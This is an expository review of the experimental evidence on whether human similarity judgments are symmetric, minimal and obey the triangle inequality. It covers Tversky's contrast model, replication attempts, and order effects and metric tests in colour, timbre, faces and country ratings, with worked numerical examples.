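If the salience of separate features adds up, then *f(A)* = *f(A∩B)* + *f(A−B)*, and likewise for *B*. The difference in the square brackets is then the difference in salience between the two items:

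*S(a,b)* − *S(b,a)* = (α − β)[*f(B)* − *f(A)*]

The judgments are therefore symmetric if the items are equally salient or if α = β. Tversky expects α = β when the question has no direction. His focusing hypothesis is that when the question has a direction, people focus on the subject and give more weight to its distinctive features, so that α > β. If this is true and *b* is more salient than *a*, both factors on the right are positive, and *a* is more similar to *b* than *b* is to *a*.

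Suppose someone knows 6 features of a small country and 10 of a large one, and 4 of these are shared. The small country then has 2 distinctive features and the large one has 6. If every feature has a salience of 1 and θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the similarities are

- small to large: 4 − 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 6 = 1.5
- large to small: 4 − 0.5 × 6 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5

The difference of 1 matches the formula, since (0.5 − 0.25) × (10 − 6) = 1. If α and β were both 0.375, the similarity would be 1 in both directions.

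To predict the direction of an asymmetry from the formula, a researcher has to know which item is more salient and which one people treat as the subject. If the researcher infers either of these from the similarity judgments themselves, the model can fit an asymmetry in either direction.

### The evidence from Tversky and Rosch

For ratings, Tversky measured salience separately. He and Itamar Gati chose 21 pairs of countries in which one seemed more prominent, such as the USA and Mexico, and had 69 Israeli students pick the more prominent country in each pair. Another 69 students chose which country should be the subject of a phrase comparing the two, and for every pair most chose the less prominent one. For example, 66 of the 69 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse.

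Two further groups of 77 students rated the similarity of the same pairs on a 20-point scale. The two groups saw each pair in opposite orders, and in each list the more prominent country was the referent in only some of the pairs. As the model predicts, the average rating was higher when the more prominent country was the referent. The difference was significant across pairs (*t*(20) = 2.92) and across participants (*t*(153) = 2.99), both p < 0.01. Dividing the second *t* by the square root of the number of participants (154) gives a small effect of about 0.24 standard deviations. A study would need about 135 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that size.

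When two groups of 23 students judged difference instead, they judged the prominent country to differ more from the other than the other did from it, which also follows from α > β. Tversky found the same asymmetry in similarity ratings for 16 pairs of geometric figures. In half of the pairs one figure had a better form, and in the other half one was more complex. Two groups of 67 students rated how similar the figure on the left was to the one on the right, and their ratings were higher on average when the less salient figure was on the left.

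These ratings all depend on a sentence with a subject and a referent. Tversky and Yoav Cohen instead measured errors in an experiment with block letters. They flashed two letters for about a millisecond each, 630 milliseconds apart, and 32 participants pressed one key for "same" and another for "different". Participants knew in advance which letter was the standard in each block of trials. The standard appeared on the left for half of the participants and on the right for the others, so the direction of comparison did not coincide with the order in which the letters appeared.

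Some of the letters contain others. An E, for example, is an F with an extra line, so Tversky counted E as more salient. If each line is a feature with a salience of 1, the similarity of F to E is 3θ − β, and the similarity of E to F is 3θ − α. If α > β, people should mistake F for a standard E more often than E for a standard F. Across the 19 pairs of this kind, they answered "same" on 17.1 per cent of trials when the standard contained the other letter and on 12.4 per cent when the other letter contained the standard. Because people could answer only "same" or "different", a preference for naming certain letters can't explain the result.

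Tversky also reanalysed two older experiments with sounds. In 1957 Ernst Rothkopf played pairs of Morse code signals to 598 people, who said whether the two were the same. Myron Wish used a similar procedure in 1967 with patterns of three tones. The table compares how often people answered "same" in each order, for signals of different lengths.

| Data | Comparisons | More "same" with shorter first | More "same" with longer first | Equal | Average difference |
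|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rothkopf, all | 555 | 336 | 181 | 38 | 3.3 points |
| Rothkopf, one signal contained in the other | 195 | 128 | 55 | 12 | 4.7 points |
| Wish | 386 | 241 | 117 | 28 | 5.9 points |

The order of the signals clearly mattered, although the significance tests treat the comparisons as independent even though many of them share signals from the same set of a few dozen. The support for the focusing hypothesis is weaker. Tversky acknowledges that nothing in the task marks one signal as the subject. He assumes that longer signals are more salient and that people focus on the subject, and then infers from the result that the first signal is the subject. If the asymmetry had gone the other way, he could have concluded that the second signal was the subject.

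In a 1975 study that Tversky summarises, Eleanor Rosch compared prototypes, such as pure red, a vertical line or the number 100, with variants, such as an off-red, a tilted line or 103. In sentences with hedges such as "virtually", people generally put the prototype second, so they preferred "103 is virtually 100" to "100 is virtually 103". In another task, Rosch fixed one item at the origin of a semicircular board and had people place the other so that its distance matched how far apart the two felt. People placed the items closer together when the prototype was the fixed one, and this held for colours, lines and numbers.

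The board task doesn't use a sentence, but Tversky still has to assume that the fixed item is the referent. With that assumption, the result agrees with his. Rosch attributed the asymmetry to the special role prototypes play in how people process information. Tversky's account implies that it should also appear between two variants if one is more salient.

### How robust rating asymmetries are

Twenty-two years later, Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, tried to extend Tversky's result but could not reproduce it. In their first experiment, 84 students rated 12 pairs of animals and 12 pairs of countries on a 9-point scale, and each student saw a given pair in only one direction. Other participants had largely agreed on which animal was larger or more ferocious and which country was larger or more populous. When the pairs appeared without unrelated items mixed in, the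 average rating for animals was 4.88 in both directions. For countries, it was 5.48 when the prominent country was the referent and 5.39 when it was the subject. Five of the country pairs came from Tversky's study, and these showed no asymmetry either.

A study of 84 people would miss an effect of 0.24 standard deviations about four times in ten, so one such result is weak evidence against Tversky. But Aguilar and Medin followed it with a larger experiment, in which 261 students rated the similarity or difference of 30 pairs, such as zebra and skunk. The average similarity ratings again hardly depended on direction. In the version where participants only gave ratings, the average was 4.54 with the prominent item as the referent and 4.60 with it as the subject, a slight difference in the opposite direction to Tversky's prediction. However, on average only 70 per cent of people in this experiment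 chose the same item as more prominent, compared with 92 per cent in an earlier study by Tversky and Gati.

Some participants also listed the features that came to mind. When they judged similarity, they listed more distinctive features for the subject than for the referent (an average of 57.1 against 51.1 per pair), as the focusing hypothesis predicts. Their ratings did not show a corresponding difference. People may therefore focus on the subject without this having much effect on their ratings.

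Aguilar and Medin did find an asymmetry when each participant judged both directions, one immediately after the other. For 12 pairs chosen because one item was clearly more prominent, the average similarity was 4.22 with the prominent item as the referent and 3.97 with it as the subject. They chose this design to emphasise direction, but it may also have led participants to think their two answers should differ, so the result doesn't show that people would make the distinction unprompted.

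Aguilar and Medin also repeated a 1996 experiment by Catrambone, Beike and Niedenthal, who had reported small but reliable asymmetries between familiar and unfamiliar countries. This time the difference was less than a tenth of a rating point and not significant, even after they combined two versions to get twice the original number of participants. Aguilar and Medin conclude that rating asymmetries appear only under quite limited conditions. They note that even in Tversky's country data, the asymmetry went in the predicted direction for only 15 of the 21 pairs.

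### What the sentence contributes

Some of the evidence for asymmetry may reflect language. Gleitman and colleagues (1996), in *Similar, and similar concepts*, reproduced Tversky's asymmetry with 20 words and phrases that people regard as symmetrical, including "equal" and "identical". If *a* equals *b*, then *b* equals *a*, so when people treat the two orders of an "equal" sentence as different in meaning, the relation itself can't explain the difference.

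Gleitman and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the sentence. In "*a* is similar to *b*", word position makes *b* the point of reference and *a* the thing to be located. They found that this happens even with nonsense nouns, about which people know nothing that could make one more prominent. "*a* and *b* are similar" puts both items in the subject position, so it gives them the same role. An asymmetry that appears only with the directional sentence is therefore poor evidence that two experiences are related asymmetrically.

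People's preference for one phrase over its reverse is even weaker evidence. The contrast model's usual explanation is that people say "North Korea is similar to China" because that order makes the similarity greater. By the same reasoning, they should say "China is different from North Korea", because that order makes the difference greater. *Reference-point Reasoning and Comparison Asymmetries* (Bowdle and Medin, 2001) tested this with 40 students and 32 pairs, including animals, colours and countries. Half of the students rated their preference between the two orders of "similar to" sentences, and half did the same for "different from" sentences. The scale ran from 1 to 6, and ratings above 3.5 meant that they preferred the prominent item second.

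The average was 4.77 for "similar to" and 4.03 for "different from". Both groups preferred to put the prominent item second, so they could not have been choosing the order that made the stated relation strongest. Bowdle and Medin attribute the preference to well-known items being useful as landmarks, and Bowdle and Gentner (1997), in *Informativity and Asymmetry in Comparisons*, attribute it to how informative each direction is. Under either explanation, the people Tversky tested could have preferred one phrase about North Korea by 66 to 3 even if the two countries seemed equally similar to them in both directions.

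The landmark explanation still allows asymmetric ratings. Bowdle and Medin suggest that a comparison can change how a person thinks of the less prominent item, making it more like the landmark. The two orders would then produce different similarities, but the difference would arise during the comparison.

### Order effects in sounds

Asymmetries also occur without a directional sentence. In *Acoustic and Categorical Dissimilarity of Musical Timbre*, Siedenburg, Jones-Mollerup and McAdams (2016) studied timbre, the quality that distinguishes a trumpet from a violin playing the same note. Musicians rated pairs of sounds from three sets: 14 instrument sounds, 14 unfamiliar synthetic sounds made by altering instrument recordings, and a mix of seven from each. In each trial, they heard two half-second sounds, 300 milliseconds apart, and answered the undirected question "How dissimilar are these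 two sounds?"

Twenty-four musicians, who heard each pair in one order, rated pairs of one recording and one synthetic sound as more dissimilar when the synthetic sound came first (*t*(48) = 5.3, p < 0.001). Of the six comparisons the researchers made, only this one met the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0083. The order effect across the whole mixed set had a p-value of 0.037, which would be significant only without the correction. The effect for pairs of one recording and one synthetic sound appeared again in 24 other musicians who heard the mixed set in both orders (*t*(48) = 4.3).

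This replication makes chance an unlikely explanation, but Siedenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from perception or from a change in how people judged. Raters also agreed much less on these pairs than on the others. The average correlation between two people's ratings was about 0.3, compared with roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for the other sets in the first group of musicians. People may have had no common standard for comparing a trumpet with a sound they could not identify.

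The direction of the timbre asymmetry is a problem for Tversky's account of the Morse data, which took the first signal to be the subject. If the first sound is also the subject for timbres, a pair should seem more similar when the unfamiliar sound comes first, but people judged it less similar. The timbre result fits the focusing hypothesis only if the first sound is the referent, which Siedenburg and colleagues consider plausible because hearing one sound affects how the auditory system processes the next. But then the first item would have to be the subject for Morse signals and the referent for timbres.

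### Order effects in colours

Colour is the usual test case for comparing the structure of experiences. *A Quantum Geometric Framework for Modeling Color Similarity Judgments* (Epping, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed test of whether colour similarity judgments are symmetric. The experiment used nine colours equally spaced in hue, which make 81 ordered pairs including each colour with itself. Each trial showed one colour for 250 milliseconds to the side of a central cross. After another 250 milliseconds, the second colour appeared in the centre, and the participant rated how similar the first was to it, from 0 (most similar) to 7 (most different).

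The researchers recruited 45 people for three versions of the experiment and kept 40. Each person rated every ordered pair four times. The versions differed in whether the trials came in the same order in both halves of the session and in how long the second colour stayed visible. People were consistent. The typical correlation between their ratings in the two halves was 0.83 to 0.91, depending on the version.

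Of the 36 pairs of different colours, six showed a significant order effect before correction for multiple comparisons, and two did after controlling the false discovery rate. Chance would produce about two significant effects before correction. The two that survived correction make it likely that some colour judgments depend on order. They don't show how common this is among colours in general, partly because Epping and colleagues chose colours that they thought might produce asymmetries. Forty people may also be too few to detect a small effect in the remaining pairs.

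The direction of the asymmetry again conflicts with earlier results. Epping and colleagues counted pure red, green and blue as focal, or prototypical, and the other six colours as non-focal. People tended to rate a focal colour followed by a non-focal one as more similar than the reverse. The instructions make the first colour the subject of the comparison, so this is the opposite of what Rosch found. If people instead judged the second colour against their memory of the first, the two results would agree. Epping and colleagues also cite two studies of faces that found opposite asymmetries. People could tell two faces apart more easily when the better example of a category came first in one study and second in the other.

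To test whether salience could predict the asymmetries, they calculated it in two ways from each colour's red, green and blue values. One measure uses the share of the strongest component, and the other uses the contrast with the grey background. Each correlated with the asymmetries at 0.50 and so explained 25 per cent of their variance. Both measures give the three focal colours a value of 1 and the other six nearly identical lower values, so both amount to the distinction between focal and non-focal colours and hardly provide independent support.

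### The triangle inequality and the models in the colour study

Epping and colleagues checked the same ratings for violations of the triangle inequality. They converted each person's average rating *r* into a similarity, *s* = (7 − *r*)/7, and counted a violation whenever

*s(a,c)* < *s(a,b)* · *s(b,c)*

Under Shepard's exponential link, the triangle inequality requires the similarity of colour A to colour C to be at least the similarity of A to B multiplied by the similarity of B to C, because multiplying two exponentials adds their distances. Each ordered pair could have up to 280 violations, one for each combination of seven intermediate colours and 40 people. The data contained violations that a standard model with points and distances can't produce.

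The number of violations depends heavily on how ratings are converted to similarities. Suppose someone rates *a*–*c* at 7, and both *a*–*b* and *b*–*c* at 6. As distances, these ratings easily satisfy the triangle inequality, since 7 is less than 6 + 6. After conversion, they violate it, because *s(a,c)* is 0, which is less than the product of the other two similarities, 1/7 × 1/7 ≈ 0.02. A rating of 7 on all four trials becomes a similarity of zero, which no finite distance can produce under Shepard's law. Any third colour that the person rated below 7 from both colours in such a pair then produces a violation. Noise in the averages can add more.

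The researchers then compared two kinds of model. One places colours as points, with optional parameters for biases towards particular colours and for the direction of comparison. The other, the quantum model, represents colours as directions in a space and treats a comparison as two successive steps, so that the order can matter. It borrows only the mathematics of quantum physics and isn't a theory of quantum processes in the brain. The researchers positioned the colours using ratings from a separate group of people, who saw both colours at once, and then fitted the remaining parameters to each person in the main experiment.

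| Three-dimensional model | Free parameters | Squared error | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, no extra parameters | 0 | 767.5 | 279.4 |
| Points with colour biases | 9 | 600.7 | 252.0 |
| Quantum, no extra parameters | 0 | 1520.9 | 501.0 |
| Quantum with order parameter | 1 | 658.6 | 235.6 |

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for each free parameter to a measure of the error, and a lower BIC is better. Epping and colleagues prefer the quantum model with one parameter for how much weight a person gives to the first colour relative to the second. Its BIC is 16.4 lower than that of the best model with points. But the model with colour biases has a smaller error than the quantum model, and has a higher BIC only because it has eight more parameters, each of which adds about 5.8 points.

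The quantum model therefore succeeds mainly because it is economical. Without its order parameter, it does much worse than a plain point model, which is fully symmetric, so the parameter must do more than account for a few order effects. The best quantum model also predicted fewer violations of the triangle inequality than the researchers found, and in a different pattern. The comparison gives some reason to take directed models of colour seriously, but it doesn't show that colour experience has a quantum structure or that point models with biases are inadequate.

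A larger set of colours shown in both orders would help to settle how common the asymmetries are. *Perceptual Color Difference Modeling Using Machine Learning and Human Similarity Judgments* (2026) describes a newer dataset, large enough that the researchers repeated 400 colour pairs to check consistency. Participants rated the pairs on a four-point scale, once with a gap between the two colours and once without. The paper's list of saved data includes the participant, the pair, the calculated colour difference and the rating, but doesn't mention which colour was on which side. Saving the positions, and swapping them for the repeated pairs, would have tested symmetry with almost no extra work.

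### Testing minimality

To test minimality, a researcher has to present each item with itself. The contrast model predicts that some items will be more similar to themselves than others are, which the axiom rules out. An item has no features that distinguish it from itself, so the formula reduces to

*S(a,a)* = θ*f(A)*

More salient items are then more similar to themselves. If each line adds one unit of salience, a block E has a self-similarity of 4θ and a block F has a self-similarity of 3θ. This could explain Tversky's observation that people call some identical pairs "same" more often than others.

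The model can't explain the other failure Tversky mentions, where people identify an item as something else more often than as itself. An item can't share more features with another item than it has itself, so *S(a,b)* can never exceed *S(a,a)*. But people may favour some answers whatever they see. If they call a blurred F "F" on 40 per cent of trials and "E" on 50 per cent, they may simply be more inclined to answer "E". A same–different task avoids this problem, though people can still answer "same" more readily for some standards than for others.

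When people rate pairs on a scale from 0 to 7, an error on an identical pair can only push the rating up, so the average will be slightly above zero even if the two items always look exactly alike. The researcher should therefore test whether the averages differ between items by more than the variation in repeated ratings of the same item would predict. Even a reliable difference might come from memory if people see the items one after the other. In the colour experiment of Epping and colleagues, the two patches appeared at different times and in different places, so an "identical" pair was identical only in colour.

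That experiment and the timbre study both included identical pairs, so researchers could use their data for such a test. The sum in a Gromov-Wasserstein comparison includes the diagonal, so the results would matter for it unless the researcher fills the diagonal with zeros for both people and machine.

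## Testing the triangle inequality

Tversky adapted his example of Jamaica, Cuba and Russia from William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba geographically, and Cuba was similar to Russia politically when Tversky wrote in 1977, but nothing comparable links Jamaica to Russia. If these dissimilarities were distances, the distance from Jamaica to Russia would be greater than the other two combined, which would violate the triangle inequality. But Tversky wrote that such examples do not necessarily refute the axiom, and that neither ordinal nor interval data can readily refute it. Every test therefore needs an extra assumption, and the result can depend on which one the researcher makes.

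### Why ratings alone cannot refute it

Interval data tell us how large one difference between ratings is compared with another, but not where zero lies. Temperatures in Celsius are like this. A researcher with interval data may add the same constant to every dissimilarity between different items. The direct route then grows by the constant once, but the detour grows by it twice, because it has two legs. The violation disappears as soon as the constant is at least

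*d(a,c)* − *d(a,b)* − *d(b,c)*

The averages of 2.5, 3.5 and 9 in the earlier three-item table break the triangle inequality by 3. Adding 3 to each gives 5.5, 6.5 and 12, which satisfy it exactly. To remove every violation in a whole table, the constant must be at least as large as the largest violation in any triple. Subtracting a constant can create a violation. Dissimilarities of 3, 3 and 5 satisfy the inequality, but subtracting 2 from each gives 1, 1 and 3, which violate it.

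Ordinal data allow even more freedom, because a researcher can replace the dissimilarities with any numbers between 1 and 2 that keep the same order. Each dissimilarity is then at most 2 and the sum of any two is at least 2, so any ranking of the pairs is compatible with the triangle inequality. Ordinal data can still violate symmetry, however. If people find *a* more similar to *b* than *b* is to *a*, no rescaling that preserves this order can make the two similarities equal. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) therefore includes an index of how well the order of people's judgments fits the conditions for symmetry.

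A rating scale need not have a natural zero. On the scale that Kawakita and colleagues used for colours, 0 meant "very similar", so two visibly different colours could get a 0. The scale doesn't measure how far apart such colours are.

Averaging ratings across people can also create violations that no individual produced if different people rate different pairs, as in the 93-colour study. If generous raters happen to judge *a*–*b* and *b*–*c* while strict ones judge *a*–*c*, the average dissimilarity for *a*–*c* can exceed the sum of the other two. This can't happen when every person rates every pair and each person's dissimilarities satisfy the inequality, because the averages then satisfy it too. The 93 colours also form 129,766 triples, so even a small rate of error could produce many apparent violations.

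### The corner test

In *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, Tversky and Gati (1982) added the assumption of segmental additivity, that distances along a straight line add up exactly. Under this assumption, a constant can no longer be added to every distance, because it would be added once to the length of the whole line but twice to the sum of its two parts.

Drawings of house plants could vary in plant height and pot width, with three levels of each. Drawing *a* has a short plant in a narrow pot, and *c* has a tall plant in a wide pot. Drawing *m*, with a medium plant in a medium pot, lies on the line between them. Drawing *b* has a tall plant in a narrow pot, so it is at the corner of the route from *a* to *c* that changes the plant first and then the pot.

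By the triangle inequality, the direct route from *a* to *c* is no longer than the route through *b*. By segmental additivity, the direct route equals the route through *m*. Together they give

*d(a,m)* + *d(m,c)* ≤ *d(a,b)* + *d(b,c)*

Therefore, *a*–*m* cannot be longer than *a*–*b* if *m*–*c* is also longer than *b*–*c*. A researcher can test this from the order of the judgments alone, even though the triangle inequality by itself cannot be tested that way.

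The medium drawing doesn't have to look exactly halfway between the others. Suppose *b* is a distance *X* from *a* and *Y* from *c*, while *m* divides these differences into *p* and *X* − *p*, and *q* and *Y* − *q*. With Euclidean distances, the squares of *a*–*m* and *m*–*c* add up to

*p*² + (*X* − *p*)² + *q*² + (*Y* − *q*)² ≤ *X*² + *Y*²

so they can't both exceed the corresponding distances to the corner. Uneven steps therefore can't produce a false violation in a Euclidean space, as long as the levels are in the right order.

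Tversky and Gati predicted that people's judgments would fail this test. Under their coincidence hypothesis, objects that differ on two separable dimensions seem more dissimilar than the triangle inequality and segmental additivity allow, given the objects' differences on each dimension. Dimensions are separable if people can easily attend to one without the other. The prediction comes from a model in which people judge similarity by comparing features. Drawings *a* and *b* have exactly the same pot, which counts as a common feature, whereas *a* and *m* share neither pot nor plant. People may therefore find *a* more similar to *b* than to *m*, even though *m* is closer to *a* in height.

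Tversky and Gati found support for the hypothesis in a series of studies using house plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms. They collected judgments of similarity and dissimilarity, classifications, inferences and recognition errors. The recognition errors matter most here, because an unusual use of the rating scale can't explain them. The effect depended on how separable the dimensions were, how obvious the dimensional structure was, and how easily people could distinguish the levels of each dimension.

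Tversky and Gati conclude that the triangle inequality and segmental additivity can't both hold for separable attributes, but their results don't show which of the two fails. The table compares three ways of combining the differences in the plant example, counting each change of level as one step.

| Pair | Steps in height and width | City-block | Euclidean | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
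| *a*, *b* | 2, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| *a*, *m* | 1, 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |
| *a*, *c* | 2, 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

City-block distance adds the steps on each dimension, while the measure in the last column adds their square roots. Only the last column makes *a*–*m* longer than *a*–*b*, as the coincidence hypothesis predicts. This measure still satisfies the triangle inequality, since the path from *a* to *c* through *b* is 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83, no shorter than the direct distance. But it violates additivity, because the two halves of the line from *a* to *c* add up to 4, more than the direct distance. People's judgments could therefore fail the corner test even if their dissimilarities satisfied the metric axioms.

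Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann (2008), in *Similarity, Kernels, and the Triangle Inequality*, also defend a metric without additive segments, which they derive from Shepard's law. If we treat each stimulus as a vector of length 1 and the similarity *s* of two stimuli as their inner product, the distance between them is √(2 − 2*s*). If similarity halves with each step, stimuli one step apart are at a distance of 1, stimuli two steps apart are at a distance of only 1.22, and no two stimuli are more than 1.41 apart. This conversion doesn't change how pairs are ordered by similarity, so it can explain the corner results only if the original similarities already have the right order.

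Colour patches should pass the corner test more easily, because the dimensions of a single patch are integral: people tend to see them as a whole. Hyman and Well, in *Perceptual separability and spatial models*, compared similarity judgments of single colour patches with judgments of divided cards, where one part varied only on one colour dimension and another part only on a second. The Euclidean rule suited the single patches. The results for the divided cards and for geometric figures suggested that the city-block rule may suit simple stimuli with perceptually distinct dimensions.

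In the table, the Euclidean rule puts *a*–*m* well below *a*–*b*, so it passes the corner test. This makes colour a favourable case for treating experiences as points in a space, but a poor guide to faces or household objects. The results with the divided cards also suggest that the right rule depends on both the colours and how the experimenter displays them.

### Assuming Shepard's law

A researcher can instead assume a link function. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, used Shepard's law, which fixes the zero by giving a similarity of 1 to items at no distance. This leads to the condition that Epping and colleagues later applied to their colour ratings:

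*s(A,C)* ≥ *s(A,B)* · *s(B,C)*

Yearsley and colleagues call it the multiplicative triangle inequality.

The study recruited 431 people online and assigned each to one of two lists, one with 19 triplets of countries and the other with 21 triplets of general items. The researchers chose triplets in which two pairs should seem similar and the third should not. In "razor, knife, fork", for instance, the first two are sharp blades and the last two are cutlery. Participants rated each pair once on a scale from 1 to 9, with both items on the screen. The researchers excluded people whose ratings varied too much or too little, leaving 191 for the countries and 197 for the general items.

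They converted the ratings to similarities between 0 and 1 and counted how many people violated the inequality for each triplet. They decided in advance which pair should be the least similar. If they had picked each person's lowest rating afterwards, random errors would have produced more apparent violations.

Of all possible combinations of three ratings, 25 per cent break the inequality, and this served as the estimate of the chance rate. The violation rate was significantly higher for 4 of the 19 country triplets and 10 of the 21 general ones. The Jamaica example was among those 14.

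| Triplet | People who violated the inequality |
|---|---|
| Razor, knife, fork | 59.4% |
| Feather, fur, bear | 54.3% |
| India, Pakistan, Iran | 49.7% |
| Jamaica, Cuba, Russia | 41.4% |
| Mexico, USA, Canada | 39.3% |
| North Korea, China, Japan | 32.5% |
| Australia, UK, Zimbabwe | 7.9% |

With 40 tests, a Bonferroni correction would leave three country triplets and seven general ones significant. Yearsley and colleagues also repeated the analysis without ratings of 1 for *A*–*B* or *B*–*C*. Such a rating becomes a similarity of 0, which makes a violation impossible. The chance rate rose to 33 per cent, and 3 of 19 country triplets and 14 of 21 general ones were significant. The country result was no longer significantly higher than the one in twenty they expected from false positives (p = 0.067).

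Yearsley and colleagues chose triplets that were likely to violate the triangle inequality, so they describe their result as proof that violations exist, not as an estimate of how common they are. They mention an earlier study that calculated similarities from lists of features and found violations at a rate of at most 0.13 per cent, though direct ratings might give a different rate.

Even the proof that violations exist depends on the chance rate. Yearsley and colleagues consider 25 per cent conservative, but random error could produce a higher rate among people who obey the inequality. Suppose someone's true similarities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, which are exactly at the limit. Errors in the ratings would cause an apparent violation about half the time. Only two of the 40 triplets had violation rates above 50 per cent, and only "razor, knife, fork" was far above it. Some people may still have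 consistently violated the inequality for the other triplets, but since each person rated each pair only once, we can't distinguish them from people whose ratings crossed the limit by chance.

### How the link changes the result

Suppose someone rates *A*–*B* and *B*–*C* at 7 and *A*–*C* at 4 on the 1–9 scale. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 8 gives similarities of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.375. Under Shepard's law, *A*–*C* should be at least 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, so these ratings violate the triangle inequality. They satisfy it if similarity instead follows a Gaussian curve, *s* = e^(−*d*²), which falls slowly at first and then more steeply.

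| Link | *A*–*B* and *B*–*C*, each | Detour | Direct route | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, *d* = 1 − *s* | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.625 | broken |
| Exponential, *d* = −ln *s* | 0.288 | 0.575 | 0.981 | broken |
| Gaussian, *d* = √(−ln *s*) | 0.536 | 1.073 | 0.990 | satisfied |

Under the Gaussian link, the triangle inequality requires a similarity of only 0.316 between *A* and *C*, so the actual value of 0.375 satisfies it. Yearsley and colleagues reject this link for their data because the evidence for it comes from people with long training in identifying easily confused stimuli, while their own participants saw clearly different items once each. This is a reasonable argument for the exponential link over the Gaussian, but it doesn't show that ratings of countries follow either curve.

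Similarities of exactly 0 inflate the number of violations here, as they do in the colour data of Epping and colleagues. The reanalysis doesn't remove this problem, because it keeps ratings of 1 for *A*–*C*. Researchers who use this test should therefore report how many violations remain under other links, and how many remain when the lowest rating is treated as a small positive similarity instead of 0.

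The researcher should also count violations for each person, as Yearsley and colleagues did, because averaged similarities can break the multiplicative inequality even when no individual's do. Suppose one person's similarities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.09, and another's are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.09. Both people just satisfy the inequality, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. But their averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.09, which violate it because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is more than 0.09. Judgments about Jamaica and Russia could show the same pattern if some people thought mainly about geography and others mainly about politics.

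One person could also switch between geography and politics from one pair to the next. Carol Krumhansl proposed in 1978 that people emphasise the dimensions two items have in common, so Cuba and Russia are close in a space defined by communism even though they are far apart overall. Each judgment could then be a genuine distance, but in a different space. Yearsley and colleagues object that this account doesn't predict when people will narrow the comparison or which dimensions they will use.

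They prefer the quantum model of similarity. In a simple version, Jamaica and Russia are directions at right angles, with Cuba halfway between them, and the similarity of two countries is the squared cosine of the angle between their directions. This gives 0.5 for Jamaica and Cuba, 0.5 for Cuba and Russia, and 0 for Jamaica and Russia, which breaks the multiplicative inequality. But the angles are 45, 45 and 90 degrees, which satisfy the triangle inequality. So a model can predict the violation and still represent the countries in a metric space, because the violation comes from the formula that turns angles into similarities.

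### Testing for Euclidean structure

Procrustes alignment and many other analyses need the items to be points in a Euclidean space, which the metric axioms don't guarantee. To test this, a researcher puts the squared dissimilarities in a table *D* and calculates the kernel matrix

*C* = −½ *QDQ*

where *Q* subtracts the average from every row and column. A negative eigenvalue rules out Euclidean distances, but Laub, Macke and colleagues, in *Inducing Metric Violations in Human Similarity Judgements*, point out that the data may still be metric, so the researcher has to check the triangle inequality separately.

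An example from the pattern-recognition site 37steps has three points that are 10 apart and a fourth that is 5.8 from each of them. These distances barely fit in a Euclidean space, because the centre of the triangle is 5.77 from each corner and no point can be closer than that to all three. If the three 5.8 distances were shortened equally, they would stop fitting in a Euclidean space before they violated the triangle inequality.

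| Distance of the fourth point from the others | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue | Euclidean | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 | 0.23 | yes | satisfied |
| 5.5 | −2.31 | no | satisfied |
| 4.8 | −7.72 | no | broken |

This test also depends on where the scale's zero is. Adding a constant to the squared dissimilarities between different items raises every eigenvalue by half that constant, except the one that is always zero. In the middle row, adding 4.62 would be enough to make the data Euclidean.

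The eigenvector for a negative eigenvalue helps identify which points make the distances non-Euclidean. For the four points, it is proportional to (−1, −1, −1, 3), and the largest entry corresponds to the fourth point. Laub and colleagues used this idea to test whether a single stimulus could make a person's judgments non-Euclidean.

The researchers used 20 photographs of faces. Eight were clearly male, eight clearly female, three had been labelled male about half the time in earlier studies, and one was an average face. Three observers rated the similarity of all 190 pairs on a five-point scale, four times each. For each observer, the researchers selected a set of clearly male and female faces whose dissimilarities were close to Euclidean. Adding one ambiguous face to this set produced a clear negative eigenvalue for all three observers. For the first observer, whose results they describe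 in most detail, it also produced several violations of the triangle inequality.

Laub and colleagues suggest that the ambiguous face leads people to weight its features differently from one comparison to the next. It might look more male next to some faces and more female next to others. If so, a person's judgments could be close to Euclidean for most stimuli, and a few ambiguous ones could cause the violations. A researcher who finds a violation should therefore remove the stimuli one at a time to see whether the violation depends on just a few of them.

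However, the researchers chose the starting sets because they were nearly Euclidean, so adding almost any other face might have made the fit worse. A better control would have added a clearly male or female face that had been left out of the set. The experiment, which had only three observers, shows that one face can disrupt the pattern, but not that ambiguity is the reason.

### Diminishing returns in colour

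Colour scientists have often relied on segmental additivity to estimate large differences from small ones. In a Riemannian space, the length of a small step can vary from place to place, and the distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them. If grey *B* lies on the shortest path from grey *A* to grey *C*, the distances *A*–*B* and *B*–*C* must therefore add up exactly to *A*–*C*.

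In 2022, Roxana Bujack and colleagues tested how perceived differences between greys add up. People saw three greys at a time and chose which of two was more similar to a reference, as Brainard explains in *Proximity matters*. The researchers then compared two models. One placed the greys along a line and added up the distances. The other passed the distances through a curve before predicting people's choices. The second model predicted new choices better, and its curve flattened out, so a large difference counted for less than the sum of the small differences that make it up. Bujack and colleagues call this diminishing returns.

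This finding violates additivity but satisfies the triangle inequality. If *A*–*B* and *B*–*C* are both 1, additivity predicts that *A*–*C* is 2. A value of 1.41 falls short of that sum, which the triangle inequality allows. To violate the inequality, a large difference would have to exceed the sum of the smaller differences it spans. "Non-Riemannian" therefore doesn't mean "non-metric". *The Geometry of Color in the Light of a Non-Riemannian Space* (2025), for instance, uses a non-Riemannian metric to model diminishing returns.

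The evidence for diminishing returns comes from people's errors. A rising curve doesn't change which of two differences is larger, but it can make them harder to tell apart. If perceived difference grew with the square root of distance, distances of 1 and 2 would seem 0.41 apart, while distances of 9 and 10 would seem only 0.16 apart, so people would make more mistakes with the larger pair. They would also make more mistakes if their judgments became noisier as the differences grew, so the conclusion depends on the model's assumptions about noise.

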